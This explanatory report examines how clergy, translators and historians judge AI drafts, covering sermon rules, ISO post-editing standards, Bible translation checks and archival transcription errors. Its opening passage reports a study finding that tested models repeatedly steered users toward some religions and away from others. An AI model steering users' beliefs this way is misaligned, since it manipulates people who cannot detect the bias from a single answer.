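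Some evidence suggests that models favour particular religions. A study by the Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI found that every model it tested repeatedly steered users toward certain beliefs, according to Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026). The models were biased in favour of Catholicism, Baha'i and Sikhism and against Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. They also mentioned religion in only 16% of their answers about grief and loss, though human raters considered it relevant 59% of the time. Leaving religion out is less clearly a mistake than misquoting a verse, since a grieving person may not want to hear about it. The steering is a bigger problem for clergy, because nobody could detect it from a single answer.

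Many churches use the word "formation" for the way study and prayer shape a person. Leo compared the brain to a muscle that dies if it is never used. Gong told students at Brigham Young University that members "will not grow spiritually" if AI writes their talks. The Southern Baptist guide likewise objects to cutting short the growth of wisdom. This concern overlaps with deskilling, but it also covers faith and character, which a test of skill would not measure. The argument is hard to reconcile with the permission to use AI for research, because if a preacher grows by searching through commentaries, having a chatbot do the searching takes away some of that growth. The handbook allows AI for research but insists on "individual work", and it leaves members to decide how much searching to do themselves.

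Leo gave the most weight to who is speaking. He told the priests that to give a true homily is to share the faith, and that AI will never be able to do that. Al-Sharif makes a similar point in his seven conditions for a mufti. Three are kinds of knowledge: of the sacred texts, of contemporary life and custom, and of the law's purposes and its methods for weighing opinions. A machine might conceivably acquire those. But a mufti must also be a Muslim, be pious, and be able to bear responsibility for the verdict, and a program would not gain any of these qualities by becoming more accurate.

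A mufti is also responsible for more than a lawyer who signs a brief. Al-Sharif says a mufti must understand a ruling's context and effects before passing it on, even if the ruling is correct.

Even if AI has no faith to share, a believing priest might share his own faith in words that AI drafted, so the argument about who is speaking justifies reserving less to people than it first seems to. Preachers have used other people's words for centuries. In 1547 the Church of England issued a book of ready-made sermons for its clergy to read aloud. Leo would probably answer with his next sentence, which says that people want to see the priest's own experience of having known and loved Christ. A borrowed text cannot describe that experience. This is a good reason for a priest to write his own homily, but a much weaker reason to write his own handout on the history of the Psalms.

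More accurate AI would resolve only the concern about mistakes. If a model never misquoted a text and always explained who disagreed with whom, a rule based on the risk of error would no longer have a purpose. But a priest who let the model write his homilies would exercise his mind no more than before, and might be more tempted to use it because the drafts were so good. The model would still be neither a believer nor a mufti. A tool that questioned preachers about their drafts might help with their formation, but that would be a different use of AI, which accuracy alone would not bring about.

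Given these reasons, some of the rules should last longer than others. Singapore's scholars could reasonably check IftaSG's research less closely if it built up a good record. No test score would satisfy Leo, because neither of his reasons depends on how often AI is wrong.

### What clergy do in practice

Surveys disagree widely about how many clergy use AI. In Barna's *New Research*, only 13% of the 442 pastors said they did not use it at all. Lifeway Research's *Pastors' Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a phone survey of 1,003 Protestant pastors in September 2025, found that 42% used AI for ministry, and most of those were only experimenting. Part of the gap may come from the questions, since a pastor who once asked a chatbot for ideas could count as a user in Barna's survey but might not describe that as using AI for ministry. Lifeway's survey is the better guide to overall use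 because it drew its sample at random from a list of all Protestant churches. Barna's online survey set quotas for church size, denomination and region, but its respondents may be more comfortable with technology than other pastors.

Barna did the research with Gloo, a company with an interest in the result. Religion Unplugged's *Most Pastors Wary Of AI To Interpret Scripture, But Still Use Technology* quotes a Gloo executive advising pastors to choose AI tools "aligned to God's word". Gloo's interest doesn't prove bias, but it is another reason to prefer Lifeway's figure for overall use.

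Barna's survey is more useful for comparing tasks. Half of the pastors used AI to generate ideas, 36% for biblical or theological research, and 24% for writing or editing sermons. The last figure includes both pastors who ask for a shorter closing paragraph and those who ask for a whole sermon. The Latter-day Saint handbook allows editing, so the 24% does not show how many pastors have gone beyond what most religious bodies allow. ChurchTechToday reports that 64% of preachers have used AI in sermon preparation. Its question was broader, and 43% of the church leaders in its survey use AI every day, which suggests a sample of enthusiasts.

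Barna presents the 24% as nearly double the 12% who were comfortable using AI to write sermons in 2024, but acknowledges that the questions measured different things. *Many churches lack AI policies despite widespread support among pastors, study finds* (Mbah) reports a closer comparison from the new survey, in which 27% of pastors felt positive about AI writing sermons. Approval seems to have risen, though the wording of these two questions also differs.

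Pastors were most willing to accept AI for tasks furthest from personal ministry. In the same survey, 64% felt positive about AI developing programmes for Bible studies and small groups, 37% about AI writing prayers, and 10% about spiritual counselling. Practising Christians were far more accepting, with 58% positive about AI-written sermons and 47% about counselling. These figures weaken Leo's claim that people want to see the priest's faith, but they don't disprove it. Respondents were giving opinions about a technology, and might feel differently if they learned that a chatbot had written a sermon they had just heard in church.

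Lifeway's survey gives a rough measure of which reasons pastors find persuasive. Asked to select their concerns from a list, 84% were concerned that AI content must be assumed to contain errors and edited, and 81% that it is difficult to make sure AI uses only reliable sources. 55% agreed that God has always shared his Word through people and that AI isn't a person. Baptists chose this more often (66%) than Methodists (47%). The list did not include Leo and Gong's point that preparation forms the preacher, so the survey doesn't measure how many pastors share their concern.

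The largest of these surveys covers congregations instead of individual pastors. Researchers at the Hartford Institute for Religion Research used an autumn 2025 questionnaire that asked more than 7,400 American congregational leaders how often their congregation used generative AI. About 6,000 answered, and two in three said not at all. Studying Congregations' *Where AI Meets the Holy Spirit* (2026) reports that congregation size predicted use better than anything else the researchers tested. Of congregations with 50 or fewer worshippers, 79% reported no use, compared with 24% of those with more than 250.

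A smaller group described their use and attitudes in their own words. Few non-users gave a theological objection, and environmental and ethical concerns were far more common. The congregations that used AI most were also the most likely to name a limit on its use, and that limit was theological. One leader wrote that staff and elders "use it a lot" but not for sermon work.

Heavy use of AI can go together with firm limits, at least by leaders' own reports, partly because a congregation that never uses AI has little reason to decide where to stop. The account gives no percentages for this finding, and the leaders' answers do not show whether the limits came before the heavy use or developed with it, or whether staff follow them. *Where AI Meets the Holy Spirit* questions whether fear of errors explains the limit on sermons, since a model trained closely on a tradition's own texts might well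 be more careful about doctrine than a pastor drafting quickly on Saturday night.

### The case for AI help

Pastors who favour AI usually cite their workload first. Naomi Sease Carriker, a Lutheran pastor in North Carolina, compared the weekly sermon to "a mini research paper" in Michigan Public's *We asked clergy if they use AI to help write sermons* (2025). Barna's research on job satisfaction found that pastors value preaching, teaching and helping believers to grow, but spend more of their time on events, administration and managing staff and volunteers. If AI did some of the paperwork, they would have more time to visit the sick or sit with bereaved families. Hartford International University makes a similar argument in *How Ministry Leaders and Churches Are Embracing AI with Purpose & Faith*, a blog post that also promotes its ministry degree.

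This is a good argument for using AI on newsletters and meeting minutes. It is less convincing for sermons, because preaching is among the tasks pastors find most meaningful. Still, a pastor with a funeral on Friday and two parishioners in hospital might reasonably decide that three hours are better spent with them than with commentaries. Visits also help a pastor become a better preacher. Leo himself wants the homily to suit the particular parish, and a priest learns about a parish mainly by spending time with its people.

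None of these surveys measured whether pastors spend the time they save on visits or on other work, such as more newsletters. The help also does not seem to be reaching the churches that need it most. Barna suggests that AI fills a gap for small churches that cannot afford communications staff, but the smallest congregations in the Hartford data were the least likely to use it.

Few churches have told their pastors which of these uses are acceptable. In Barna's survey, 94% of pastors thought churches should provide some guidance on AI, but 79% said their own church had none. Another 17% reported informal guidance and 4% a formal policy. A separate survey of 1,306 church leaders, by Barna and the company Pushpay, found AI guidelines in only 5% of churches. Barna's *How Church Leaders Are Using AI (And What Concerns Them Most)* explains that Barna and Pushpay recruited these respondents through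 their own networks. The close agreement with the 4% may therefore be partly luck. Some pastors may also belong to denominations with national guidance.

Many pastors have no rule from their church and have to set their own. Carey Nieuwhof, who trains church leaders, advises pastors to write the first draft themselves and consider AI only afterwards. This rule is easy to follow and preserves much of the work that forms a preacher. It doesn't prevent mistakes, because a chatbot asked to polish a sound draft can add a verse that doesn't support the draft's point.

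## How do translators and their clients decide when a machine draft is acceptable?

The translation industry has had an international standard for correcting machine output since April 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT. Clients and translators agree beforehand on how good a translation has to be and who will check it, because clients often can read only one of the two languages and can't easily judge the result themselves. In Bible translation, even the expert who approves the text often can't read it.

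### Revision and post-editing

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, has a separate standard for each of the two usual ways of working. ISO 17100 covers translations that a person writes. The translator checks the text, and a second person, the reviser, then compares it with the original. ISO (2015) distinguishes this revision from a review, in which someone reads only the translation. Revision is compulsory, but a review happens only if the client requests one (Fidalgo, *A Text-Linguistic Approach to Translation Standards*).

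The difference matters for a contract like the German supply contract mentioned earlier. German contracts commonly state duties in the plain present tense, so *der Lieferant informiert den Kunden* means that the supplier must inform the customer. "The supplier informs the customer" is good English, and a reviewer who sees only the English has no reason to question it. A reviser who compares it with the German should change it to "shall inform".

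The standard requires revisers to have the same qualifications as translators: a degree in translation, a degree in another subject plus two years of full-time translating, or five years of full-time translating. They also need experience of translating or revising in the text's subject. Fidalgo objects that a person can meet these conditions without ever having revised anything, and that the standard requires revisers to compare the translation with the original but gives no method. She suggests that its main purpose is to certify the process rather than the translations.

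ISO 18587 (ISO, 2017) covers post-editing, which means correcting a machine translation instead of translating from the start. Full post-editing should give a result comparable to a human translation, while light post-editing should give one that is merely comprehensible. A light post-editor would probably leave "The supplier informs the customer" unchanged, since anyone can understand it. The standard's requirements apply to full post-editing, and an annex covers light post-editing.

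The 2017 standard lists no step in which a second person revises the post-editor's work. ATC, a trade body for British translation companies, describes a continuing debate over whether post-editing should count as revision. One view treats the machine as the translator and the post-editor as the reviser. Another holds that the post-editor is the first person to work on the text, so someone else still has to revise it. The second view seems right for contracts and other texts where mistakes are serious, because under ISO 17100 two people read the German, and only one does if post-editing counts as revision.

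The boundary between the standards is also unclear. ISO 17100 excludes post-edited machine output, but a note in its definitions says that a translator who uses machine suggestions inside a computer-aided translation program isn't post-editing. Accepting the same machine sentence could therefore count as translation or post-editing, depending on how the person was working.

Neither standard sets a single level of quality. The reviser judges whether a translation suits "the agreed purpose", and ISO 18587 has an annex on what the client and the provider should settle in advance. A company might reasonably order light post-editing to learn roughly what a competitor's brochure says, but it would be unwise to do so for a contract it is about to sign.

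ISO is now revising both standards. Crossley reports in *ISO 18587* that the new post-editing standard will put more weight on the client's requirements and on assessing risk. She also reports that the drafters wanted to replace "machine translation" with "non-human translation" to include generative AI, but ISO's rules barred them from changing an existing standard's title. They seem to have found a way around this, since the draft that Germany's standards institute, DIN (2026), opened for comment from 11 September to 11 November is about "non-human translation output". Its table of contents (DIN, 2026) includes a separate clause on revision, a set of questions for deciding whether a text is suitable for post-editing, and an annex on software that estimates translation quality.

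These agreements work best when the client is also the person who will rely on the translation. When a publisher is the client, its readers rely on the translation, but nobody asks them which level of post-editing they would accept.

### Professional control or refusal

The American Translators Association (ATA) accepts AI as long as a qualified person is in charge. In a statement its board approved on 3 May 2025, the ATA describes AI as useful for predictable, low-risk content and for first drafts that an expert will revise, and says it speeds up work in areas such as crisis response. It sees the main danger as a bad translation that looks accurate to anyone who doesn't know both languages. Quality also varies widely between language pairs, which users may not realise. For medical, legal, financial and public-sector work, the association says only a trained professional who knows the subject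 can ensure accuracy.

No literary translator had served on the task force that drafted the statement. After members of the association's Literary Division complained, the board adopted their additions in August (Fairweather-Vega, 2025, *Literary Translators’ concerns now addressed in ATA’s AI Task Force statement*). One new sentence warns that AI translations of creative works risk "distorting and flattening the style of the original". Another passage objects that developers have trained models on copyrighted books, including translations, without regard to the rights of the people who wrote them. The additions inform literary translators of the risks but don't tell them to stop using AI.

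CEATL, the European Council of Literary Translators' Associations, goes much further. Its *Statement on Artificial Intelligence* calls the machines "translatoids" and says they generate text but do not translate. CEATL rejects the idea that some genres are suitable for AI, arguing that this creates a dangerous division between high literature and everything else. It also rejects the argument that AI would open up minority languages, because a system may work through a dominant language and because publishers would lose translators' advice on which foreign works to publish. CEATL wants an opt-in rule for training AI on authors' work, no public money for publishing that uses generative AI, and labels on the resulting books.

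The two bodies disagree mostly about what correction can achieve. The ATA's position makes sense if the trouble with a machine draft is its mistakes, because an expert can fix them. CEATL argues that the draft influences the expert through priming bias, the tendency to be swayed by the first option the machine offers. A translator who has already read a flat but correct sentence may never think of a livelier one. If this happens often, post-editing won't fix the flattening that the ATA's own literary members warned about.

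Translators' aims differ by field, which partly explains the split. In *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI*, Chechelnitsky, Gururaja and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 translators in January and February of that year. Those in law and medicine cared most about consistency and literal accuracy, and a uniform style does little harm there. One who worked on advertising and news said that a text about meditation "has to be meditative". The interviewees tended to favour using the tools, but only if the user was trained for the particular task and could catch the errors, which is close to the ATA's view. The sample came partly from the first author's own contacts, so we can't tell from it how common this view is.

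CEATL's position is hardest to defend for books that nobody would otherwise translate. *Dutch Publisher’s AI Translation Plan Sparks Industry Concern*, in Publishers Weekly, reports that a Dutch publisher planned to use AI to translate fewer than ten titles, all commercial fiction, whose English rights it had not sold and did not expect to sell. It had asked the authors' permission and planned a single editing phase. Without AI, these books would probably have had no English edition. CEATL could reply that a publisher that learns to do this cheaply will also do it for books whose rights it could have sold, and something like that seems to have happened in France.

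### Pay, contracts and Harlequin

Translators have little professional control if they can't afford to refuse a job. American publishers commonly pay literary translators 12 to 16 cents a word, according to PEN America's *Fairness in Publishing*. A 2022 survey by the Authors Guild, which represents American writers, found an average of 13 cents, or $10,400 for an 80,000-word novel. Only 11.5% of the translators who responded earned their entire living from translation. As freelancers, literary translators have no right to bargain collectively, so no union can set a minimum rate or a rule on AI.

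In 2024, for the first time in the European Language Industry Survey's history, most freelance translators reported falling prices. In Britain, 36% of translators in a January 2024 Society of Authors survey said they had already lost work to generative AI, and 8% said they had used it because a publisher or other client asked them to, according to the European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024). Slator's *GenAI in Literary Translation* adds that 43% said AI had reduced their income. The society has about 12,500 members and received 787 replies, only some of them from translators. People who had lost work had more reason to answer, so the true shares may be lower.

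The clearest case of a publisher changing its workflow is the romance imprint Harlequin in France. On 15 December 2025, the French literary translators' association, ATLF (2025), and a campaign group announced that Harlequin was telephoning several dozen of its regular translators to tell them their current contracts would be their last. An agency called Fluent Planet would run the novels through translation software and hire freelancers to post-edit the results. Some translators had worked for Harlequin for up to twenty years. Because French law treats them as authors rather than employees, they had no right to notice or unemployment benefit.

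HarperCollins France, which publishes the series, gave Publishers Weekly a milder account in *Harlequin France to Test AI Translation* (2026). It said it was "conducting tests" with Fluent Planet, whose experienced translators used AI for part of their work, and that it had not translated any collection solely by machine. Sales had been falling, and it wanted to keep publishing as many titles as possible at a low price, €4.99 for one series.

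The two accounts are compatible, because a novel that a freelancer has post-edited, however lightly, is not translated "solely" by machine. They differ mainly on scale, since "tests" is an odd word for a change that ends dozens of working relationships. Neither side mentioned which level of post-editing the agency would do, which is the most important term of the deal for readers.

### What happens to translators' sense of their work

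Mao and Zheng studied how translators who use AI see themselves in *Does GenAI Reliance Undermine Translators’ Roles and Identities?* (2026). They interviewed 41 translators in spring 2025, 39 of them Chinese, and then analysed 268 responses to an international survey. Most interviewees (63.4%) reported little disruption to their professional identity. They often used AI only for low-stakes tasks, or had done post-editing before. Another 24.3% felt that AI was eroding their identity, and the rest were redefining their job around it. Some translators who felt that AI made them stronger called themselves "word surgeons" or "translators with wings". Novices more often chose images like "brick carriers" and "word babysitters".

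The interviewees' working conditions had changed more than their self-image. Just over half (51.2%) described falling rates, tighter deadlines and less work, and clients frequently gave freelancers post-editing jobs at a discount. The size of the discount affects quality as well as income. Suppose a client pays half the usual rate for post-editing that takes three-quarters of the usual time to do properly. The translator's hourly pay falls by a third. The translator can restore it only by working faster than the job allows, and checking the draft against the original is the easiest step to skimp on because the client can't see it.

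In the survey, translators who relied on AI for complex tasks, such as creative work, tended to think AI contributed more value. Those who came to see AI as a collaborator were somewhat less satisfied with their jobs, though the evidence was weak. Translators who knew more about AI were less dissatisfied. Mao and Zheng conclude that overreliance harms professional identity, especially in work that needs expertise.

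That claim is stronger than the data support. The model explained 8.5% of the variation in job dissatisfaction due to AI, 4.1% of the variation in feeling under-recognised and 1.6% of the variation in perceived loss of status. It left nearly all the differences between translators unexplained, and it had no measure of pay. Because the survey was done at a single point in time, it also can't show whether knowing about AI protects translators or whether contented translators are keener to learn about it. The analysis excluded people who did not use AI, and anyone who had already left the profession was unlikely to answer.

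### One verse through the Bible translators' checks

ISO 17100 requires a reviser to read both languages, a condition Bible agencies often can't meet. A translation consultant, the specialist who advises a project and usually has to approve its text before publication, knows biblical Greek or Hebrew and has experience with many translations. But *The eBible Corpus* (Akerman et al., 2023) counts more than 3,000 languages with Bible translation in progress, and a consultant may be responsible for several that he or she doesn't speak. Agencies have therefore developed ways to check a text through other people.

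The Forum of Bible Agencies International, an alliance of the main organisations, has published shared principles since 1999. The principles commit members to translating without losing, changing or embellishing the meaning, and to testing the translation as widely as possible in the community that will use it. The following example shows the usual checks on one verse, Mark 4:38, with an imaginary language, team and mistakes. In the verse, Jesus is asleep in the back of a boat during a storm, and his frightened disciples wake him and ask, "Teacher, don't you care that we are perishing?"

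First, the team, which has finished translating Luke, asks an AI model trained on that translation to draft Mark. In this verse the model uses a verb that means to lose one's way. The verb may come from the story of the lost sheep in Luke 15, where the Greek has the same word that Mark uses for perishing. A person working closely from the Greek could make the same mistake. The team's three translators read the draft and correct its spelling and word order, but they have known the story since childhood and don't notice the verb.

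The draft also contains a decision that English readers would probably miss. Like many Pacific languages, this one has two words for "we", one that includes the person addressed and one that excludes him. Greek has only one, so Mark's wording doesn't show whether the disciples think Jesus will drown with them. Including him makes their question a warning about a shared danger, while excluding him makes it sound more like a reproach. The language has no neutral "we", so the team must choose. The machine draft already uses one of the two words, with no note that the reading is disputed.

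The next step is back-translation, in which someone translates the draft back into a language the consultant reads, here English. Larson's textbook *Meaning-Based Translation* (1984) recommends using a bilingual person who has not read the source text. Such a person is easy to find for a leaflet on malaria, but for a Gospel, the people with the best English may well be active in the church and have heard the story many times.

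The back-translator reads the disciples' question, which in the translation means roughly "don't you care that we have lost our way?" She knows that the men are in a storm and afraid of drowning, so she may take the verb as a figure of speech or assume she has misread it. She writes "don't you care that we are perishing?", which corrects the error in English but leaves it in the translation. The consultant compares her English with the Greek and finds an exact match. Her English also hides which kind of "we" the translation uses, unless the team has told her to mark it.

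A polished back-translation is less useful than an awkward one because the back-translator may have accidentally tidied up errors in the draft. Consultants often ask for a word-for-word version alongside the free one, since a literal phrase like "we have-lost-path" is harder to tidy up by accident. They may also have a second speaker translate the draft aloud, a sentence at a time, without seeing the first back-translation. Both precautions can fail if everyone involved already knows the story.

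Comprehension testing instead checks what native speakers understand from the translation. Many teams do it before the back-translation, or do both more than once. A tester reads the passage aloud to native speakers who had no part in the work, preferably including some who don't know the story, and asks them to retell it or answer questions. In *The Theory and Practice of Translation* (1969), Nida and Taber suggested a related test in which one person hears a passage and then explains it to someone who hasn't heard it.

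The tester asks why the men were frightened. A fisherman answers that it was getting dark and they no longer knew where the shore was. This is a sensible answer, since Mark has mentioned that it was evening. If only one listener says it, he may not have been paying attention, but if three do, the fault is probably in the text. The wording of the question matters, because "Were they afraid of drowning?" would have suggested the right answer and hidden the error again.

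Listeners can't catch every error either. They would understand both versions of "we" and have no reason to object to whichever one they heard. A fluent mistranslation that fits the story can therefore pass a comprehension test. The test shows what the text means to its readers, but someone still has to establish whether Mark meant that.

The consultant and the team usually go through the text verse by verse, checking it against the back-translation, the test results and the original. A consultant who knows that the Greek verb can mean either "perish" or "be lost" might ask where else the team uses its word, and whether it could describe a man whose canoe had sunk. If the translators say no, because the word is used for goats, they change the verb. The consultant then asks which "we" they chose and why, and they agree on the one that includes Jesus, perhaps with a note recording the alternative.

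When the consultant approves a draft at this point, they are judging the evidence as much as the text. They have never read the translated verse and rely on the back-translator, the listeners and the team's answers. The method works to the extent that these people make different mistakes. In this case, the listeners caught an error that the back-translator had corrected in the back-translation, and only the consultant, who knew what the Greek leaves ambiguous, asked about the pronoun.

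### AI in the Bible agencies' workflow

SIL Global, a Christian organisation that works on minority languages, already offers AI drafting of this kind. Its web application Scripture Forge can train a model on the books a team has finished and use it to draft others. The models come from No Language Left Behind, a translation system for about 200 languages that Meta released in 2022. The team's text is used to train the model in a language that is new to it, so people have to translate a substantial amount before the AI is any help. SIL treats the output as a first draft, which the team must edit and put through the normal checks, including the consultant's. The Forum's principles also require accuracy and testing, whoever or whatever produced the draft.

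The best measured results cover only the drafts themselves. Akerman and colleagues collected 1,009 translations of all or part of the Bible in 833 languages and tested how well the Meta models could learn to produce more. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures, from 0 to 100, how many words and short phrases a machine translation shares with a human one. The models reached 35.1 for Austronesian languages and 31.6 for Trans-New Guinea languages. These are respectable scores for languages with so little written text, and a team could probably edit such drafts faster than it could translate from scratch, at least for narrative books.

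BLEU is a poor guide to whether a verse is acceptable, however. It penalises a good translation for using different words from the reference. Replacing "we are perishing" with "we have lost our way" also barely changes the score if the rest of the passage is right, because BLEU counts matching words regardless of their importance. The score doesn't measure how long a team needs to correct a draft or whether listeners understand the result.

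SIL has also worked on scoring the quality of drafts, in a project called AQuA (Augmented Quality Assessment). Its tools compare a translation with other texts and flag verses that look unusual, for instance because something seems to be missing, so that the team and the consultant can focus on the verses that most need attention. This is a sensible use of a score, provided nobody takes the absence of a flag as approval. A tool that checks whether the team translates each Greek word consistently could give the mistake in Mark a good score, because the verb matches the one in Luke.

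Machine back-translation needs particular caution. A model can translate a draft into English in minutes and doesn't get tired, which is attractive to a project that has trouble finding back-translators. But if the model was trained on Bibles, its training data included Mark 4:38 in English many times. Given a nearly correct sentence about a storm and a sleeping teacher, it may well produce "perishing" for the same reason the church member did, since it works by predicting the likely next word. Using the same model to draft a verse and translate it back would be worse, because if the model wrongly associates two words, it could make the error in the draft and reverse it in the back-translation, leaving no sign of it in the English.

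Faster drafting may also save less time than it seems to. If drafting takes a third of a project's working time and AI halves it, the whole project takes only a sixth less time. The back-translators, the listeners and the consultant receive the same number of verses over a shorter period. A consultant who used to check two Gospels a year and now receives four can ask half as many questions about each or make the teams wait.

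## How do historians judge what an AI reading of a source is worth?

Nobody has to approve a historian's reading of a document before other people rely on it. The specialists who review an article for a journal see its argument and footnotes but rarely the documents themselves. Historians mostly trust each other to have read what they cite, and AI now does some of that reading. But the profession's most detailed guidance on AI is about teaching, not research.

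### The American Historical Association's principles

The American Historical Association (AHA), the largest body of professional historicans in the United States, set up a committee on AI in history education in 2023. The committee held conference sessions and surveyed members in May and June 2024. *AI w edukacji historycznej* (Ruchniewicz, 2026), a Polish study of the project, reports that 148 of about 12,000 members replied. According to the association's magazine, *Perspectives on History* (2025), 68.9% of respondents had redesigned courses to avoid or limit misuse of AI, and 92.6% wanted guidance and sample wording for course policies. Ruchniewicz adds that about half banned AI entirely and only 13% made it part of their teaching. Because only about 1% of members replied, these figures may not represent the rest.

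The American Historical Association's council approved its *Guiding Principles for Artificial Intelligence in History Education* on 29 July 2025. The 14 principles include warnings that AI regularly invents sources and quotations, and that it "introduces a false sense of certainty where uncertainty exists." Presenting a disputed reading as settled is much the same fault. *Guiding Principles* considers blanket bans impractical and unenforceable, and wants teachers to show students how to use AI critically. It also holds that "expertise must precede AI reliance", because students who can't yet judge an answer will accept bad ones and never learn to judge.

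An appendix sorts twelve tasks into acceptable and unacceptable uses, as a model for teachers to adapt. These five tasks show roughly how the committee distinguished the two.

| Task | Acceptable? | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Get the key points of an article before reading it | Yes | No citation needed |
| Produce a starter bibliography | Yes | No citation needed if the student checks every reference and searches elsewhere too |
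| Add points to an essay the student has written | Yes | The student must cite the AI, check the facts and rewrite the points |
| Criticise a scholar's approach using an AI summary | Never | AI often makes basic errors, and the student has not engaged with the scholarship |
| Put an AI-generated reference in a footnote without checking the original | Never | None given |

The committee ruled out four uses. One is handing in an essay that AI wrote, and the other three involve citing or discussing a work without opening it. The Society for Science's *AI Usage Chart*, which adapts the table for an American science competition, is stricter and bans AI starter bibliographies. The AHA's twelve tasks don't include transcribing or interpreting an original document, the work that most distinguishes historians from other essay writers.

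### The reception

The principles met "a flurry of negative and disparaging responses on social media", according to the American Historical Association's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). The historian Rees (2025) was more measured in *Don't Believe the AI Hype*. He called the document very thoughtful but objected that it treats AI as inevitable. He thought a few sentences, such as one calling AI a potentially "valuable collaborator", could have come from a Silicon Valley publicist.

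The committee argues for engaging with AI because students already use it and will continue to. This is a good reason for every teacher to have a policy, but a weaker one for bringing AI into the classroom, since a teacher could instead move essays into the exam hall. The principles do allow teachers to keep their courses AI-free.

According to Ruchniewicz, John Warner, a columnist on higher education, complained that the committee had avoided the hardest questions and failed to say where acceptable help becomes dishonesty. Yet Warner agrees with the committee in his column, *The American Historical Association Comes Close, but Misses*, that no set of directives could fit every class. The table is clear about the extremes but vaguer about using a chatbot as a "writing partner" to develop ideas, which may need a citation "depending on circumstances". Students probably need an answer most for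 this kind of use.

Ruchniewicz instead criticizes the committee for surveying teachers but not students, citing little research on what AI does to learning, and saying almost nothing about museums and other public history. Brendan Gillis, the AHA's staff liaison to the committee, wrote in Perspectives on History that the committee had chosen to address a limited set of concerns and meant the table to start conversations in departments. The annual report mentions several teachers who have since used the table to write course policies with their students.

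The committee's members also disagreed with each other. In a webinar that Ruchniewicz describes, Doron Ben-Atar said historians had to accept and use AI, and thought it was self-deception to believe that machines could never do the work of humanities scholars. Lee Vinsel was gloomier, saying his students mostly used AI to summarise the reading instead of doing it, so he had gone back to regular quizzes.

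Some of the document's technical claims are now out of date. It says that when a pattern leads to a false output, AI "has no way to self-correct", but large models can now correct many of the errors in other programs' transcriptions. Blevins, in *Generative AI and History in 2025*, accepts most of the ethical case against the technology but argues that it is no longer accurate to dismiss models as error-ridden autocomplete.

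### What journals require

The American Historical Association has a separate group for research and publication, the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence in History Research and Publications. It was formed in 2025 for two years, has ten members, including university press staff, and is supposed to propose guidelines or professional standards. Its page listed none in June 2026. Until the committee proposes some, each journal makes its own rules.

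Early American Studies' *EAS AI Policy* (2026) is among the strictest journal policies. It generally discourages AI and requires authors who use it to name the tool, prompts, purpose and stage of the work, both on the submission form and at the relevant point in the article. Editors may withdraw even an accepted article if they discover undisclosed use. The William and Mary Quarterly requires a general statement at the start of the article and a note wherever the author used AI substantively. The American Journal of Archaeology's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* allows AI in research if a footnote describes it, but authors must write any discussion of the results themselves. All three journals exempt help with grammar or style.

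The *Article Submission* page of the American Historical Review, the American Historical Association's journal, has no rule on AI, though the journal's publisher may have a general one. In *The Graduate Program*, Columbia University's Department of History tells students not to use AI to create any text in a dissertation because, it says, "writing is a mode of thinking", and requires them to sign a statement that they have complied.

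These rules depend heavily on authors' honesty. In the *AI Policy Editorial Consultation Report* (2026) from the Open Library of Humanities, a journal publisher, one editor admits that editors sometimes cannot tell whether a machine wrote an entire text. Even when an author discloses that AI transcribed a letter, readers still don't know whether the transcription is right. The William and Mary Quarterly has staff who check sources, which is more useful for finding errors. It asks authors who have photographs of their archival documents to share them with these checkers. The journal presents this as a way to save time, but a checker with a photograph can also compare the quotation with the handwriting.

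### From a document to a claim

A historical claim usually depends on several earlier steps. Somebody transcribes the document, works out when it was written and who the people in it were, summarises it along with other documents, and builds an argument on the summary. AI can now do any of these steps, and an error in the transcription may no longer be visible in the final argument.

Suppose a parish register contains the line "Thomas Hale, buried 12 March 1761", and an AI model misreads the year as 1767. A historian using the register also has a 1764 petition against fencing off the village common, signed by a Thomas Hale. The only man of that name in her records is a prosperous miller. She attributes the signature to him because the misread date means he could have signed. A chatbot then summarises her notes and lists the miller among the protesters. Her article argues that the village's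 richer tradesmen sided with the poor. But the miller had been dead for three years when the petition was written, and the signature belonged to somebody else, perhaps a son.

Checking the later steps would not reveal the error, because the summary matches the notes and the notes match the transcription. The footnote leads to a real register with a real entry for Hale, but the entry does not support the claim. Finding the error requires looking at the handwriting again, which nobody has an obvious reason to do.

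This makes it risky to treat transcription as clerical work. Active History's *On Generative AI in the Classroom* (2025) criticizes tools that replace "the labour of thinking and writing", but not transcription software, "assuming it works". That distinction is reasonable for a classroom, but deciding whether a clerk's stroke is a 1 or a 7 can take considerable thought. A careful reader looks at how the same clerk wrote both digits elsewhere and checks whether the entries before and after are from 1761.

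Summaries can introduce a bias even when the transcription is perfect. *The Machine's Silences* (Sanjurjo, 2026) describes a project on the registers of the royal prison in colonial Havana, which mostly record reoffending, transfers, fever and release without comment. When the team asked models to draft biographies of the prisoners, the drafts tended toward stories of adversity and redemption, and no change of prompt removed the pattern.

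A historian may also get an answer from a summary without rethinking the question. In *Generative AI and the Work of History*, Heppler (2025) recalls planning a dissertation on the American Indian Movement until a teacher had him write an essay on other historians' work about the American West. The reading reshaped his thinking, and he ended up writing a book on Silicon Valley. An accurate AI summary of the same books might have given him enough material for the essay without changing his plans.

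### Measuring transcription errors

Researchers usually score a transcription by its character error rate. *Multimodal LLMs for Historical Dataset Construction from Archival Image Scans* (2025) explains this as roughly the smallest number of keystrokes needed to turn the transcription into the correct text, divided by the correct text's length. The formula is

CER = (S + D + I) / N × 100%

where S is the number of wrong characters, D the number missing, I the number added and N the number of characters in the correct text. Word error rate (WER) is the same calculation with words.

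The line about Thomas Hale has six words and 33 characters, counting spaces and the comma. Reading 1761 as 1767 gets one character and one word wrong, so the character error rate is 1/33, or 3.0%, and the word error rate is 1/6, or 16.7%. Writing "buryed" for "buried" or "Hall" for "Hale" gives the same scores, although the first error does no harm and the second puts the man in a different family.

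Context also helps a model least with dates and names. A model can easily guess a smudged "buried" from the surrounding letters, but nothing in the line makes 1761 more likely than 1767. *Error Patterns in Historical OCR*, a 2026 comparison of two models on historical text, found the highest error rates in short lines and suggests that longer lines help by providing context. Registers and account books consist largely of short entries.

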